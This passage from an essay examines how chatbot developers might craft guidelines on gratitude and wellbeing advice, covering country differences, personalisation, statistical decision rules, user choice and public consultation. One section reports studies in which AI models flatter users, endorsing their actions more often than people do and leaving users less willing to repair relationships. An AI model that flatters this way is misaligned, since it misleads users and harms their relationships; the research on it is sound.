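People within a country differ far more than country averages do, so the results would not justify a chatbot encouraging gratitude in every Mexican user and no Norwegian ones. Tsai and colleagues found a gap of d = 0.32 between European Americans and East Asians in how much they want excitement. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen European American would want it more than a randomly chosen East Asian only about 59% of the time, so a chatbot that guessed from this difference which of the two wanted it more would be wrong about 41% of the time.

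A language model might also exaggerate how alike people in a group are. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study that compared the answers of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with those of models told to answer as members of each group. The researchers concluded that models can misrepresent these groups and flatten the differences within them. Correcting a model's estimates for one region can also change its estimates for others. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates there improved, but its estimates for other regions changed too.

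Details about the individual are a better basis for tailoring advice than nationality. In the UK trial, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who got personalised advice had slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than those who got unpersonalised advice, but no higher than the hobby group.

The drawback of personalisation is that users must reveal more about themselves. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, so developers can't treat it as a neutral way to improve accuracy.

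### Judging it by the prediction interval

A developer could instead adopt a guideline only if the prediction interval for the practice's effect lies entirely above zero, meaning that the practice should help in almost any new country. This costs much less than running a trial in every country, as long as researchers have already tested the practice in many of them. By this standard, gratitude exercises qualify as a way to improve mood but not life satisfaction.

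If the smaller estimate of how much countries differ is right, a strict rule would give up gains in life satisfaction in about 30 of the 34 countries to prevent small losses in the other four. That may be too cautious for an optional three-minute exercise, but it makes more sense for something that is hard to undo, such as advice to leave a job.

The rule could also make a poor proxy more attractive, because mood is more likely than life satisfaction to pass the test. A developer who trained a chatbot to improve whatever outcome passed would be optimising for a few minutes of better mood. To prevent this, the developer should choose the outcome that matters before looking at which intervals exclude zero.

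An interval for countries also doesn't rule out harm to individuals. A gratitude letter could improve the average mood in every country and still upset someone who is estranged from their family.

### Stating the general good and letting users choose

The instruction "Help users respond to kindness in ways they choose" would let one person write a letter, another cook a meal for a neighbour and a third do nothing. It would also let people drop a task, and for a tired parent, cancelling something might be the best suggestion. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research in which both people and chatbots were far more likely to suggest adding activities than cutting back.

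One risk is that a chatbot goes from respecting users' choices to praising whatever they choose. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who used the flattering one were more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher.

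The harm may continue over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. People who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. This result would be especially bad for a guideline about responding to kindness, because the chatbot could make other people's kindness seem inadequate.

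Developers can let users make their own choices without having chatbots flatter them. A chatbot can leave a user to decide whether to write to her brother and still tell her that he may have had a point. Cheng's team has found ways to make models less flattering. According to Stanford University (2026), even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

A principle can also be too general to guide anything. "Be good for the user" is compatible with suggesting a gratitude list, advising against one or changing the subject. A developer can test a principle by showing several people pairs of replies and asking which reply fits it better. If they agree barely more often than they would by chance, the principle needs examples or limits. One useful limit would be to mention gratitude exercises only when a user asks for ways to feel better, and to describe the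 usual benefit as small and possibly brief.

### Asking the people affected

The last approach is to let the public help write the guideline, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did in Collective Constitutional AI. Designers could use a similar process to ask people in Norway or Japan whether they want a chatbot to bring up gratitude at all, and whether a stronger sense of debt to others should count as a benefit.

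Researchers on pluralistic alignment study how a model should respond when people's values differ. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three possibilities. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user or developer selects, or give each answer as often as the population would.

If 60% of people in a country like the idea of gratitude exercises and 40% dislike it, the first model would explain both views. The second would follow the view the user had chosen. The third would recommend the exercises in 60% of its replies, which might represent the country fairly but would make the advice to any one person depend on luck. The first two suit personal advice better, though a user who wants a quick suggestion may not want to read several views or choose settings.

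Consultation takes time and money, and small groups are easy to miss. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A religious minority that is 5% of the population would have only about 50 people in the sample, and a margin of about 14 points. Its members could strongly oppose a practice that the majority approves, so organisers would need to recruit extra people from such groups and decide when their objections should outweigh the vote.

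People from different groups may also agree more easily on broad statements such as "respect everyone" than on advice about gratitude letters. A developer that kept only the statements with wide support could end up with principles too general to guide the model.
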